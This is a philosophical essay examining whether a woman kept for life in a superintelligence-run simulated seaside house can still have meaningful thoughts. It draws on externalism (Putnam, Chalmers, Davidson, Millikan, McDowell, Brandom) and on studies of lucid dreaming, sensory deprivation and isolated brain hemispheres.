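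Brandom's account also risks circularity. To treat the woman as committed to the shirt's being red, her brother apparently has to think that she is, and that thought already has content. Brandom answers that people can treat a remark as right or wrong in practice, for instance by acting on it or punishing the speaker, before anyone can put the judgement into words. This may explain how a group could begin to have thoughts together. It is harder to tell whether such reactions are ever precise enough to give a remark one definite content.

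The most familiar objection is that some creatures seem to think even though they can't give reasons. A ten-month-old baby looks for a toy under the cloth where she last saw it, and a dog waits at the door at the hour when its owner usually comes home. Most people, and most psychologists, would say that the baby thinks the toy is there and that the dog expects its owner, though neither has ever made or defended an assertion. If they can have thoughts, a woman with no one to argue with presumably could too.

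Brandom replies by distinguishing sentience, being awake and able to feel, from sapience, the ability to understand and use concepts. Babies and dogs are sentient, and adults talk to babies as if the babies could give reasons, until eventually they can. In the lecture on Hegel, he also allows animals a primitive kind of error. A hungry animal treats something as food by eating it, and if it is still hungry afterwards, it was wrong. The animal can make this error without other animals, provided that some of what it eats doesn't satisfy its hunger.

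The reply answers the most obvious counterexamples to the theory, but it also limits the theory's support for the essay's argument. On Brandom's theory, the woman in the house by the sea might lose the ability to judge that the shirt is olive and still be awake and feel comfort or discomfort, much as a dog does.

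## Whether a simulated world is a real environment for its occupant

The woman in the house by the sea looks out of the window and finds that the tide is in. On McDowell's account, she can see this only if there is a fact for her to take in, but there may be no water within miles of the clinic. Premise 2 of the essay's argument is that she is related to her surroundings in the same way as the demon's victim is to his, in every respect that matters to mental content. This premise is false if the simulated bay is a real environment for her and the victim has nothing like it.

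### Words inside a vat

In *Brains in a vat*, the first chapter of *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam imagines a planet whose people have never seen or imagined a tree. One day a passing spaceship drops a picture of one. The people wonder whether it shows a building or some kind of animal, and never come close to the truth. The picture shows a tree to us, but only a strange object to them. Even if one of them then has a mental image exactly like a forester's image of a tree, Putnam thinks it isn't an image of a tree either, because nothing connects this person's use of the image with trees.

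This is a form of externalism, the view that what people think depends partly on their surroundings and history, not only on the state of their brains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* notes that many current theories of content more or less entail externalism, because they explain what a concept is about by its causal relations.

Putnam then supposes that every thinking creature has always been a brain in a vat. Automatic machinery tends the brains, and a computer gives them a shared hallucination in which they can talk to one another. When one of them thinks "there is a tree in front of me", the thought can't be about wooden trees, because they have never had anything to do with the brain's use of the word. The word might instead refer to something closely connected with that use: trees in the hallucination, the electrical impulses that cause the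 experience of a tree, or the features of the program that produce those impulses. On any of these readings, the brain is right to think there is a tree in front of it.

Putnam concluded from this that the sentence "we are brains in a vat" is false whoever thinks it. It is false for people who have never been in a vat. For people who have always been in one, "vat" refers to something in the hallucination or the program, and they are not inside that.

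Putnam therefore starts from much the same idea as the essay, that thought needs a connection with what it is about. In his thought experiment, the words of brains confined for life still have meaning, though they refer to different things. But his brains are much better off than the demon's victim, because they have one another and a computer that has been running all their lives.

### Chalmers on virtual objects

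David Chalmers defends a stronger view in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003), written for the website of the film *The Matrix*. He argues that people who had always lived in a simulation would have real hands and real chairs, and that most of their beliefs would be true. He thinks Putnam's causal connections prove too little, so he doesn't rely on them. Eighteenth-century chemists used "phlogiston" for a substance that supposedly escaped from burning things. They used the word around real fires and gases, but it referred to nothing, and a vat-dweller's "tree" might also refer to nothing.

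Chalmers argues instead from three ideas about the universe: that computation underlies the particles physicists study, that beings outside space and time created the physical world, and that minds are outside physical space but interact with what is in it. Some physicists have taken the first idea seriously, many religious people believe a version of the second, and Descartes believed something like the third. None of these ideas implies that ordinary objects such as chairs don't exist. A physicist who discovered bits beneath electrons would conclude that electrons are made of bits, not that they don't exist.

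If all three ideas were true, and the creators had designed the computation to simulate a world, everyone would be living in a simulation. Chalmers concludes that someone who accepts that she has always lived in one should think she has learnt something surprising about what chairs are made of, much as people did when they learnt about quantum mechanics.

An obvious reply is that a simulated storm on a weather centre's computer doesn't wet anyone. Chalmers agrees that a simulation with nobody connected to it is only a simulation. But he thinks that any computation detailed enough to simulate physics has a causal structure that could also underlie physics, regardless of who built the computer or why. The computation becomes somebody's world when its processes have the right kind of causal link to that person's experiences.

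Chalmers holds that in a perfect simulation most of our beliefs would be true, and life could be roughly as good as it is outside. He developed this view in his book *Reality+* (2022) and summarizes it in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*.

### A cup of tea

A cup of tea stands on the kitchen table in the house by the sea. The computer keeps a record of where the cup is, what shape it has and how much tea it holds. When the woman looks at the table, this record helps determine the signals that reach her optic nerves, and when she lifts the cup, the same record determines how heavy it feels. As she drinks, the recorded amount of tea falls.

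Suppose she was born in the simulation. She has only ever used the word "cup" for things like this, so on Chalmers' view it refers to what people outside would call virtual cups. "The cup is full" is true if, according to the record, the tea reaches the brim. If she glances at an empty cup with a brown glaze and thinks it is full of tea, she is mistaken, and she will find out when she picks it up.

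A nurse in the clinic who says "there is no cup here" is also right, because her word "cup" refers to china cups. She and the woman in the simulation don't contradict each other, just as two people on the telephone in different towns don't when one says "it's raining" and the other says "it's dry". Chalmers gives the example of Neo, the hero of *The Matrix*, who believes he has hair while his body lies hairless in a pod. Chalmers argues that the belief is true because it is about virtual hair, which Neo has.

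The woman may still seem deceived, since she thinks she is in a kitchen but is really in a clinic. Chalmers answers a similar objection with a story about an angel. Suppose Descartes was right that minds are immaterial, and an angel inspects the mind of a man walking in the sun. The angel would find no sunlight falling on the man's mind, but would be wrong to conclude that the man was not in the sun. The truth of the man's belief depends on what his mind is connected to, not on where it is.

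Chalmers does not think that every word changes its reference in this way. He says that "friend" and "action" mean the same inside a simulation as outside. So when the woman calls her neighbour a friend, she is right only if the neighbour really is one, which presumably requires a mind. Whether a simulated neighbour has a mind depends on whether computation is enough for consciousness, a question Chalmers leaves open in the paper. Her beliefs about the objects in her house could therefore be true even if her beliefs about her friends are false.

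### Objections to Chalmers

Godfrey-Smith's criticism of Chalmers in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (2023) has little bearing on the woman, because the premise of the story is that she is in a simulation. He argues that we should not take seriously the possibility that we are living in one now, and sets aside how many of our beliefs would be true if we were.

Hanley (2016) objects to what Chalmers says about language. He examines kind terms, words such as "water" and "tiger" that pick out a kind of thing, and concludes that Chalmers' view does not overcome scepticism, though it may be attractive in other ways. If Hanley is right, someone born in the simulation might be wrong about cups after all.

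Another objection concerns space. The woman believes that her cup is round, but nothing round in the computer corresponds to it. If people grasp directly what roundness is, her belief is false. Chalmers replies that spatial words refer to whatever is responsible for our experiences of space, and cites thought experiments by his student Brad Thompson. In one, everything is twice as large as here and "one metre" refers to what we call two metres, so the inhabitants aren't wrong about the length of their tables. This example helps only a little, because things in the doubled world still have lengths, and the objection was that nothing in the program has the right spatial arrangement. Chalmers has a better reply, which is that some physicists think space arises from something that is not spatial but don't conclude that tables have no shape.

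The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus agreed with Chalmers that most beliefs inside the Matrix are true, except those about causes, such as the belief that germs cause disease. Chalmers answers that virtual germs really do cause virtual disease, because one process in the computer brings about another. This is convincing for a simulation that runs by its own laws, but less so for the house by the sea. If the woman knocks her cup off the table and the machine determines whether it breaks by predicting which outcome would please her, she is wrong to think that the fall broke it. Chalmers compares the creators of such a world to a god who interferes, and accepts that its inhabitants could have much less control over events than they think.

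The simulation would also mislead the woman about distant places if it stopped at the headland. Chalmers discusses simulations that cover only a person's surroundings and grow as the person moves. The computer stores what it has already settled and makes up the rest when someone goes to look. In such a world, he says, beliefs about nearby things are true and many beliefs about distant things are false. The woman's beliefs about her kitchen would be true, for example, but many of her beliefs about Portugal would be false. Chalmers compares this kind of world to *The Truman Show*, whose hero lives on a film set among actors, and thinks it would be more disturbing to discover than the Matrix.

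These objections would show at most that she has more false beliefs than Chalmers thinks. The essay concludes that she has no beliefs, true or false. A critic who says she is wrong about the shape of her cup assumes that she can think about the cup.

However, Chalmers can't refute the essay just by pointing to the cup. He holds that a computation is somebody's world only if it is connected to that person's experiences, and the essay questions whether the woman will go on having any. If her mind were asleep or absent and she had no experiences, the computation would be merely a simulation on his own account. He can show that she has a world if she has experiences, but he needs another argument to show that she has them.

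His hopes for virtual life also assume only partial immersion, a gentler arrangement than hers. Rodley (2025), in *The Virtual Society*, a thesis that builds on *Reality+*, notes that users of Chalmers' "reality machine" know they are in a simulation, share it with friends and family, and can leave when they wish. Rodley also finds a weak point in the book's reply to Nozick. Chalmers says that people in the machine really do things because simulations are not illusions, so his reply fails if simulations are illusions.

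### Moving in

The woman in the clinic used the word "cup" for forty years before she moved into the simulation, so Chalmers reaches a different conclusion about her. He imagines that someone secretly connects him to a simulation one night and he seems to fly to Las Vegas and gamble. His belief that he is in Las Vegas is false, because his idea of Las Vegas comes from the world he grew up in and is about the city in Nevada.

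By the same reasoning, if she takes her surroundings in the first week for the real thing, most of what she thinks about them is false. There is no china cup in front of her and no sea outside. But she still has true beliefs about where she went to school and what the oceans contain.

Her words may change in meaning over time. Philosophers discuss such changes as "slow switching", using Putnam's imagined planet Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes and taps looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, which he calls XYZ. When people there say "water", they mean XYZ. Suppose someone moves a man called Oscar from Earth to Twin Earth without his noticing. At first he still means H2O by "water", so he is wrong when he points at a lake and calls it water. PhilPapers' *Externalism and slow switching* explains that externalists often hold that over time the word comes to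 refer to XYZ instead.

Boghossian (1989), in *Content and Self-Knowledge*, distinguishes two ways this could end. The traveller might acquire a new concept and keep the old one, or the new concept might replace the old. The difference affects the woman's memories. Suppose that after many years "cup" has come to refer to virtual cups, so that "There is a cup on the table" is now true. If the new concept has replaced the old one, "my grandmother gave me a cup" is also about virtual cups, and it is false because her grandmother never owned a virtual cup. She would now be right about the table and wrong about her grandmother, without having changed her mind about either. If she has kept both concepts, "cup" has two meanings for her, and she can be right about both.

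The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* describes attempts to say which of these happens. Sanford Goldberg suggests interpreting people by their present surroundings unless there is a good reason not to. One such reason might be that the speaker means to report a particular event she remembers, especially if she would reject the new interpretation once she learned about the move. Under this rule, the woman's story about her grandmother's cup probably stays true.

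Jane Heal asks when a switch is complete. She observes that in the first few days, a traveller asked what he meant by "water" would point to a mixture of things, such as the contents of this glass and the ice he skated on last winter. Heal suggests that the switch has happened when samples from the new place have become his standard, so that he calls something "water" because it resembles those samples. He must be able to remember them and recognise them when he comes across them again.

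If simulated things can serve as samples, slow switching could lead to a different outcome from the one the essay predicts. The essay's author fears that the woman's old thoughts will eventually lose their subject and that nothing will replace them. On Heal's account, her words would acquire a new subject as they lost the old one, provided that the simulation offers her things she can recognise, such as the same chipped cup in the kitchen every morning. The boat that was blue last night and green today is too changeable to serve as a sample, and if everything in the bay behaved that way, she would have no lasting sample of anything. Her old meanings could then fade with no new ones to replace them.

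She wouldn't notice a switch, which is what worries Boghossian. He imagines coins that all look the same but whose value depends on which mint made them, so nobody could tell what a coin was worth by inspecting it. If the content of a thought also depends on outside connections, it is hard to see how people could know what they are thinking by looking inward. Boghossian calls this a paradox and admits he can't see how to resolve it, but he doesn't conclude that people don't know what they are thinking.

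Tyler Burge offers a partial solution. When the woman judges "I am thinking that the cup is full", the judgement contains the very thought it describes, so she can't be wrong about which cup she is thinking of. Boghossian objects that this doesn't explain how she knows what she thought a moment ago, or what she believes and fears. A related objection to Putnam's argument is that, if it worked, people could not know what their own words meant. Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, reports that this objection is widespread and argues that it is mistaken. Even if Burge and Ludwig are right, their arguments can reassure only someone who is thinking, and Burge's doesn't show an observer whether the woman has made a judgement at all.

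### Building a vat that works

Philosophers rarely describe the vat in detail, but Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, ask what engineers would have to build for a brain in a vat to work exactly as it does in a body. The brain would need a protective case filled with fluid and a supply of blood or something like it. Blood flow to each part of the brain rises and falls with the activity there, so the pump and its vessels would have to respond to the brain from moment to moment. Much of that activity starts in the brain itself and is unpredictable, so no outside controller could schedule it in advance. The brain and its life support would therefore have to regulate each other, as a brain and a body do.

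The engineers must then supply the senses. A device has to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in step with the brain's own signals for moving the eyes, without upsetting the life support. Thompson and Cosmelli follow Daniel Dennett in thinking that no computer could calculate all this in time, or store the answers beforehand, because there are too many possible movements. They say the best and probably the only solution is to give the brain real sense organs and limbs that it controls. These would be "synthetic, not virtual", so the engineers would have built a body in a world rather than a vat.

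Thompson and Cosmelli argue that consciousness depends on a whole living organism, not the brain alone. Ned Block disagrees. He claims that if a brain exactly like a conscious person's came together by chance from stray particles, it would have the same experience for as long as it lasted. They answer that a stomach outside a body doesn't digest anything, even if it goes through the same motions as one inside.

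The woman in the clinic already has much of what the paper requires. She has her own heart, glands and immune system, and machines exercise her muscles. She lacks the last item on the list, because when she turns her head she gets a new view of the bay instead of the clinic. The paper's phrase "synthetic, not virtual" seems to exclude her case, but the reason it gives is the practical one that no computer could keep up. The story supposes that a superintelligence has built one that can. Her movements then govern what she senses, as the paper requires, although a program responds to them instead of physical surroundings. The paper doesn't argue that a program could never do this.

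Their argument supports a more modest conclusion, that equipment good enough to sustain ordinary experience is unlikely to leave a brain isolated. It concerns consciousness, particularly the general condition of being awake or dreaming, and does little to explain what makes a thought be about cups. They also dismiss cases that people can merely conceive of, such as a man whom a demon conjures up in a void, because they think we don't know enough about consciousness to know what we are imagining. If they are right, nobody, including the essay's author, should be very confident about whether that man has experiences.

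### Descartes' hallucinated room

The essay anticipates that enthusiasts will call a personal simulated world a genuine environment, and replies with a dilemma. If the simulated house and companions are enough to give the woman's thoughts content, then the room and friends that Descartes hallucinates should be enough to give his thoughts content. The demon's victim would then have thoughts after all, and the transcendental response would fail. Anyone who wants to keep that response must say that the hallucinated room is not enough, and should then say the same about the simulated house by the sea.

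Many enthusiasts, including Chalmers, would readily give up the response because they never believed it. Chalmers thinks that part of a thought's content is internal, so Oscar and his double on Twin Earth share a thought about whatever watery-looking stuff is around them. He also discusses a person whose experiences have no cause and fall into a regular pattern by chance, and he says that nearly all of this person's beliefs about the outside world would be false. Since someone with false beliefs has mental content, Chalmers rejects premise 1 even for this person.

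The dilemma is a problem for people who accept the transcendental response but still hope the woman will keep thinking. They need a relevant difference between the house and the hallucination, and there are several candidates.

One difference is age, since the essay's Descartes is only moments old. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined a similar creature, an exact copy of himself that lightning produces from a dead tree in a swamp. He held that the copy would have no thoughts, because it had never learnt what any word meant. The copy stands in a real swamp, so if Davidson was right, the essay's Descartes might lack thoughts because he has no past, and moving him to a real bedroom wouldn't help. We then couldn't draw conclusions from his case about a woman who has spent thirty years in her simulated kitchen, because the cases differ in two ways.

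A fairer comparison is with a victim whom the demon has deceived for thirty years. Chalmers points out that whether this victim has surroundings depends on how the demon deceives him. The demon might keep a model of the whole room in mind, including the fire, and use it to work out what the victim should see whenever he moves. Chalmers thinks that the fire then exists and consists of processes in the demon's mind, just as the cup consists of processes in the computer. This victim's surroundings are therefore as real as the woman's.

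Alternatively, the demon might follow a script written before Descartes appeared. Descartes reaches for the poker and feels a poker, but only because the script has a poker at that point. If he had reached for the candle, he would still have felt the poker. Nothing he did would affect what came next. He might live for thirty years without noticing this if, by an enormous coincidence, he always did what the script assumed. But he would never have handled anything, just as a child turning the wheel of an arcade game isn't driving the car on the screen if no one has put a coin in. Chalmers' account excludes this case too, since he holds that a process carries out a computation only if it would also have responded correctly to other inputs.

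The essay suggests in a footnote that readers who dislike the demon can imagine a Descartes who forms by chance from random noise in the void. Its author treats this as a change of literary device, but it matters a great deal to whether Descartes has surroundings, because a demon may keep a model of the room and random noise contains no room.

These cases suggest four features to look for in a simulated world. Something in it should last while the occupant isn't perceiving it, so that the cup she finds in the morning is the one she left at night. It should be the common source of what she sees and what she feels. It should respond to what she does, and it should be such that it would have responded if she had done something else. And her judgments about it must be able to turn out wrong, since McDowell's constraint by facts requires that how things are does not depend on what she judges.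 A well-made simulation could have all these features. The scripted hallucination lacks most of them, and the chance Descartes has none.

Someone could therefore accept the transcendental response for victims with no surroundings, and also hold that victims with a rich and responsive simulation can think about what is in it. The response could still work against the sceptic, although the essay's author says it would not. To frighten the student by the lamp, a sceptic needs a victim with a full set of beliefs that are nearly all false. On the combined view, neither kind of lifelong victim fits that description, because a victim of chance or a script has no beliefs, and a victim of a model-keeping demon has mostly true ones.

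McDowell might not accept this combination, since Davidson's similar conclusion about a brain in a vat did not reassure him. He could add that the woman doesn't take in a fact when she looks at her cup, because a record in a computer causes her to see something unlike a record. But a chain of causes also produces the experience of seeing a china cup, and physicists describe the cup as mostly empty space, which isn't how it looks. If that doesn't prevent people from seeing china cups, McDowell needs another reason to say that nobody could see a virtual one. The virtual cup's dependence on a machine isn't enough, since according to the essay, McDowell's account allows machines themselves to perceive and think.

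Premise 2 is therefore doubtful for a stable simulation. It is more plausible for the world that Elmore's engineer described, where the computer stores the boat's colour but the woman's remark rewrites the record. Because she can't be wrong about the colour, she is hardly better off with respect to the boat than the victim of a script, who can't affect what he perceives.

The superintelligence could avoid this without making her much less comfortable. It could leave the boat blue when she mistakenly calls it green, and have someone paint it if she asks. She would still get her green boat, and she could see that it had been blue.

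## Former outsiders, people born inside and part-time visitors

The woman in the house by the sea entered the simulation at forty, so she learnt the word "boat" from real boats. Suppose the superintelligence created a girl inside the simulation and she has never left it. A man in another house stays from Friday to Sunday and works in a town outside the simulation the rest of the week. On externalist views, their ability to think about the tide outside their windows depends on these histories as well as on the quality of the simulation, so it may differ among the three.

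### Memory as a foothold

McDowell raises the subject only in one bracketed aside in his paper about the frog, which Noe and Thompson (2002) reprinted in *Vision and Mind*. He allows that a brain in a vat may be a different matter if it once had a body, because "perhaps memory can give subjectivity a tenuous foothold there", but he doesn't explain how this would work.

The essay suggests an explanation based on dreams. A sleeper has little contact with her surroundings, yet if she dreams of missing a train, she surely believes for the moment that the train is leaving. The essay attributes the dream's content mainly to its links with her waking life before and after. Memory might give content to the thoughts of the woman in the clinic in the same way.

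A photograph shows the woman's grandmother because her grandmother once stood in front of the camera, and it will keep showing her for as long as the print survives. If memories are like this, time alone doesn't stop thoughts from being about the same things, though forgetting might. The woman also doesn't need a separate memory for every thought. If she still has the ideas of a boat, a mast and the number seven, she can think of a boat with seven masts, although she has never seen one. A modest stock of old ideas could therefore support most of what she thinks in the house.

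According to the essay, the foothold probably would not last. An occupant might live in a simulation far longer than any dream lasts, and might change so much that she lost the link with her earlier life. The house by the sea could also distort her memories. She sees her brother's likeness there every day, and after fifty years she may remember her real brother as a man who always agreed with her. The superintelligence could slow this down by keeping her brain in good repair and hanging copies of real photographs on the simulated walls, although the photographs would arguably give her a little contact with the world outside.

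The foothold matters most if simulated things can't give her thoughts any content, since otherwise her words could switch to simulated boats and tides.

### A replica with no past

If memory gives the woman a foothold, a brain exactly like hers but without her past should lack one. Swampman, the lightning-made copy of himself that Davidson imagines in "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), is meant to be such a case. The replica greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. But Davidson says it can't recognise the friends, because it has never met them.

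That much is hard to deny. Nobody can remember a wedding they didn't attend, and a person's history can make a difference that examining them now wouldn't reveal. If two people have equally red skin, but one fell asleep in the sun and the other under a lamp, only the first has sunburn. Davidson's further claim that the replica has no thoughts at all is much harder to accept. When the replica walks round a chair, it seems to see that the chair is in the way, even if it has never sat in one.

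Davidson says in a footnote that he isn't denying that something created by accident or artificially could think. Swampman "simply needs time" to build up a history with the things around him. The girl created inside the simulation has plenty of time, but no amount of it will help her unless simulated cups and tides are things she can have a history with. If they are, she could begin to think after a while, though Davidson doesn't say how long.

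Ruth Millikan agrees that such a replica would have no thoughts, but for a different reason. In *On Swampkinds* (1996), she sets Davidson's story beside one of her own, in which stray molecules happen to form someone's exact double. Her reason comes from her theory of biological function. As Matthen explains in *Millikan's Historical Kinds*, she based this theory on the idea of copying, which makes functions depend on the past. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped the animals that had them survive and reproduce. Similarly, a state of a frog's brain represents a fly, roughly, if the frog's ancestors survived because such states guided them to flies. The double's heart beats and its brain is active, but neither has any such history, so on her account the heart has no function and the brain represents nothing.

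This mostly weakens the essay's case, though it seems to help it. A heart still has the function of pumping blood after a surgeon removes it. In the same way, the woman's visual system still has the function of informing her about her surroundings, even when a computer supplies all its signals. If it fails to inform her, she should have false beliefs, which the transcendental response says a being wholly cut off from the world can't have. If the girl grew from human cells, her brain has the same ancestry as anyone else's. She would have to learn what boats are, because evolution didn't give her that idea, but Millikan's account gives no reason to think her brain represents nothing.

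Many people find it obvious that Swampman thinks. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes the usual reply from philosophers who share Millikan's approach, which is that they are offering an empirical theory of what representation is, not analysing the ordinary meaning of the word, so intuitions about an imaginary case carry little weight. Similarly, chemists didn't discover the composition of water by asking people what they would call water. The reply is reasonable, but it limits what the theory can show. If the theory was built to explain how evolved animals represent things, it may not apply to a creature that didn't evolve.

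Matthen notes that philosophers also dispute whether a thing's function depends on its history at all. William Harvey worked out in the seventeenth century that the heart pumps blood, without knowing anything about evolution, and a doctor could treat Swampman's chest pain in the usual way. Millikan can answer that the doctor would be relying on luck. She defines a real kind as a group that people can generalise about for a reason. Human hearts are alike because they share an ancestry, but nothing explains why Swampman's heart is like them. This gives biologists a good reason to leave Swampman out of their generalisations, but it is a weaker reason to deny that he sees the chair.

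### Copies and children

The essay's second doubt about memory is that the many new minds enthusiasts hope for would have had no earlier contact with the real world. But some might inherit that contact. If one of Karnofsky's digital people were a simulation of a particular human brain, she would start life with that person's memories, perhaps of a childhood by a real sea. She would have them because the original person did, just as a new print shows the grandmother because the old negative did. Swampman, by contrast, resembles Davidson only by coincidence. The digital person would be wrong to think that she had stood on the beach herself, but her thought could still be about that beach.

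The girl has no such inheritance and must learn everything from her companions, so an indulgent world would harm her more than it harms the woman. Suppose she calls a cat a dog, her parents agree, and the cat turns into a dog. She then has no way to learn what either word means. The woman already knows the difference and could retain it for years in the same conditions. A superintelligence that wanted to bring up children in simulated worlds would have to correct their mistakes, rather than change the world to fit them, before it could safely be indulgent.

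Her companions could also tell her about places outside the simulation. A child in an ordinary town can think about Portugal without going there, because she has heard about it from people whose knowledge comes, directly or indirectly, from Portugal. This might work for the girl too, if what she heard was true and her companions had learnt it from the world. *Beliefs in a Vat II* criticises philosophers for often leaving the scope of brain-in-a-vat stories unclear. A story in which one person is wrong about many things is very different from one in which nobody has ever been in touch with an external world. The girl's story isn't of the second kind, because the people who built the simulation have been in touch with the world.

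### Dreamers, students and paralysed patients

Scientists have studied several kinds of people who have little contact with the world. For *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep* (2021), Konkoly, Appel and colleagues asked sleeping people questions. Researchers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States tested 36 people, hoping to question them during lucid dreams, in which sleepers know they are dreaming. The participants had practised answering by moving their eyes or facial muscles. During an afternoon nap, a 19-year-old American signalled that he was dreaming, and the researchers asked him for 8 minus 6. Within three seconds he answered 2 by moving his eyes left and right twice. They repeated the question and he gave the same answer.

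Most attempts failed. The researchers asked 158 questions during dreams that the sleepers had signalled as lucid, and received 29 correct answers, all from six people. They got no response 60 per cent of the time. About 3 per cent of the questions produced a clearly wrong answer, and most of the remaining responses were too unclear for the raters to agree on. The correct answers are unlikely to be luck, because 379 attempts with people who showed no sign of lucid dreaming produced only one correct answer.

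So at least some people can do arithmetic in a dream, but they use numbers they learnt at school, and Konkoly and colleagues note that they also remembered instructions from before they fell asleep. Even dreamed movements seem to draw on waking life. *The new science of sleep* (2024) describes an experiment in which lucid dreamers in a brain scanner signalled that they were about to clench a fist in the dream. Their brain activity then closely resembled that of someone really clenching a fist.

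These dreamers were also not completely cut off, because they could hear the questions. Some heard them through the dream, as if from a radio. Testing an isolated person by asking her a question ends her isolation.

In the early 1950s, psychologists at McGill University in Montreal deprived people of most sensation while they were awake. Bexton, Heron and Scott (1954) paid students 20 dollars a day to lie on a bed in a small room. Goggles let in light but no shapes, and gloves and cardboard cuffs dulled the sense of touch. According to Time's *Twilight of the Brain*, some students lasted six days, with short breaks for food, while others gave up after one. They had vivid hallucinations. One saw a huge set of false teeth floating down a river on a raft, and another felt pellets from a tiny rocket ship hit his arm. Afterwards they had headaches, couldn't study and wrote badly, sometimes for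 a whole day.

The experiment supports the causal claim that lack of contact impairs thinking, at least for a while. It gives little support to the constitutive claim, because the students kept having experiences and had known about teeth and rafts for most of their lives. The McGill room was also monotonous, whereas the woman has gulls, weather and company. If monotony caused the impairment, a simulated world might prevent it.

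Some illnesses cut people off more completely. Bayne, Seth and Massimini, in *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), discuss severe cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves outside the brain. Patients can become totally paralysed and lose much of their sensation, and doctors could mistake them for brain-dead. Some who recover remember being vividly conscious while paralysed. Certain doses of the anaesthetic ketamine can also block sensation without ending experience. But we know about these experiences only because the patients regained contact and described them, and they had all lived normal lives beforehand.

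### Isolated cortex

Bayne and colleagues use the term "islands of awareness" for conscious states that receive nothing from the body or the world and have no effect on either. They ask whether consciousness requires continuing interaction with the world and whether it requires a history of such interaction. If a brain revived outside its body were conscious, continuing interaction would be unnecessary. A history might still be necessary, since the brain would have had one, so the finding would be encouraging for the woman but not for the girl.

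Surgery may already have created such islands. In a hemispherotomy, surgeons treat severe epilepsy by disconnecting a diseased half of the brain from the rest of the nervous system. They leave that half in the skull with its blood supply, and the patient relies on the other half. The isolated half can't respond to questions, so researchers study its activity.

Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, compared brain-wave recordings from ten awake children before surgery and six months to three years after it. The surgery disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven children and a large part of one in the other three. Afterwards, slow waves were much stronger in the isolated cortex. The balance of slow and fast activity there resembled that of 44 healthy children in deep sleep, while the connected half looked awake.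 The researchers take this as provisional evidence that awareness in the isolated part is reduced or absent. They are cautious because people sometimes report dreams when woken from deep sleep, and because people with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, are conscious despite strong slow waves.

The isolated hemisphere probably slowed down because it had lost its connections with deeper parts of the brain, including those that keep the cortex awake. The healthy half also lost its connections with the other hemisphere, but it kept the deeper ones and did not slow down significantly. The slowing may therefore look like cognitive euthanasia on a small scale, but it probably has a different cause. The woman in the clinic still has these deeper connections, and her cortex receives a steady stream of signals. The isolated hemisphere has nothing like the substitute body that Thompson and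 Cosmelli think a working vat would need, so we can learn little about her from its condition.

Brain scans provide more hopeful evidence. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) reports scans of 26 people after a hemispherotomy and 24 healthy people. The researchers looked for the default-mode network, a set of brain regions that is more active when people daydream or remember. In eight patients, the isolated hemisphere was intact enough to analyse, and as a group these hemispheres still showed the network's main pattern. The researchers regard the network as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. It can also persist in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, so the finding is compatible with the sleep-like brain waves.

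One of the eight patients had surgery before her first birthday and a scan at 16. By then, her isolated hemisphere had gone at least fifteen years without the usual signals from the senses, after receiving them for less than a year. Of the eight, she comes closest to having brain tissue that never received sensory input. But hers did receive some in her first months, and the finding is an average over all eight patients.

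Cerebral organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue that scientists grow from stem cells, have had no contact at all. Some produce electrical waves a little like those of premature babies, but nobody knows whether an organoid could be conscious. One proposed test is to stimulate brain tissue and measure how complex its response is, since complex responses go with consciousness in people who can later report it. The title of GIGA's letter in reply to Bayne and colleagues, *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, raises the question of whether such measures would detect awareness or only complexity. Bayne and colleagues admit that even a reliable test of this sort couldn't tell researchers what an organoid was aware of, which is what the essay's argument is about. If organoids have no thoughts, that may be because they lack the senses and body that the girl has.

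The only direct test would be to raise someone inside a simulation and then talk to her once she left. Even if she came out at twenty and answered the first question sensibly, her answers wouldn't settle the dispute. Most people would conclude that she had been thinking all along. But Davidson would say that Swampman would also answer sensibly and not mean anything by it, and someone who agrees with him could say the same about her.

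### From once a week to never

The essay claims that if the transcendental response is right, the quality of an occupant's experience drops once immersion becomes full, because the experience ends. This would affect which kind of future is preferable. According to the essay, for someone who enjoys simulated weekends, each day added toward a full simulated week might be an improvement until the last one, which would eventually make the whole arrangement worthless.

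However, the drop can't come on the day someone stops leaving the simulation. Suppose the man who works in town decides one Monday not to go back, and never leaves the simulation again. At breakfast he has the same past as if he were about to catch the bus, so he should be able to think the same thoughts. Similarly, if he had died on Sunday night, nobody would conclude that he had no thoughts that weekend because he never got back to work. So although the essay links dreams to both past and future waking life, only the past can help give a present thought its content. Future visits matter because they will renew his foothold in the outside world for later thoughts.

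Whether occasional visits outside keep someone thinking depends on how long the gaps between visits are compared with how long memory can sustain thought, and nobody knows how long that is. Suppose it is three hundred years. Someone who left her simulation once every thousand years would then spend most of her life without thoughts. If Davidson is right that a new history takes time to acquire, she might also walk around outside for a while before she began to think again.

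Thought also would not have to stop all at once. The woman might lose her ideas one at a time, starting with those she had no use for in the house, such as tax returns. An idea can also become vaguer without disappearing. A man who has forgotten how rooks differ from crows can still think about black birds, and there may have been no exact moment when he stopped being able to think about rooks. The woman would still have thoughts for most of the process, though they would be fewer and cruder.

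Thought might fade slowly and then fail over a fairly short period. On Brandom's theory, an idea has content only through its connections with others, so "red" can't survive for long after "green" and "coloured" have gone. Neither McDowell nor Brandom says enough to determine whether thought would fail this way, but neither theory requires a sharp boundary between partial and full immersion.

Even without a sharp boundary, there is a good case for keeping some contact with the outside. Four hours a week is about 2.4 per cent of a person's time. Suppose the man's hours in the simulation are all equally good, and four hours in town would be worth nothing to him except to keep him thinking. He would give up 2.4 per cent of the value of his life by going, but would risk eventually losing all of it by staying in. Over a long enough life, the outing is therefore worth it if he thinks there is more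 than about a 2.4 per cent chance that the essay's argument is right. The outing would have to be real, and he might not be able to tell whether it was, because a superintelligence that noticed how tired the journey made him could decide to simulate the town as well.

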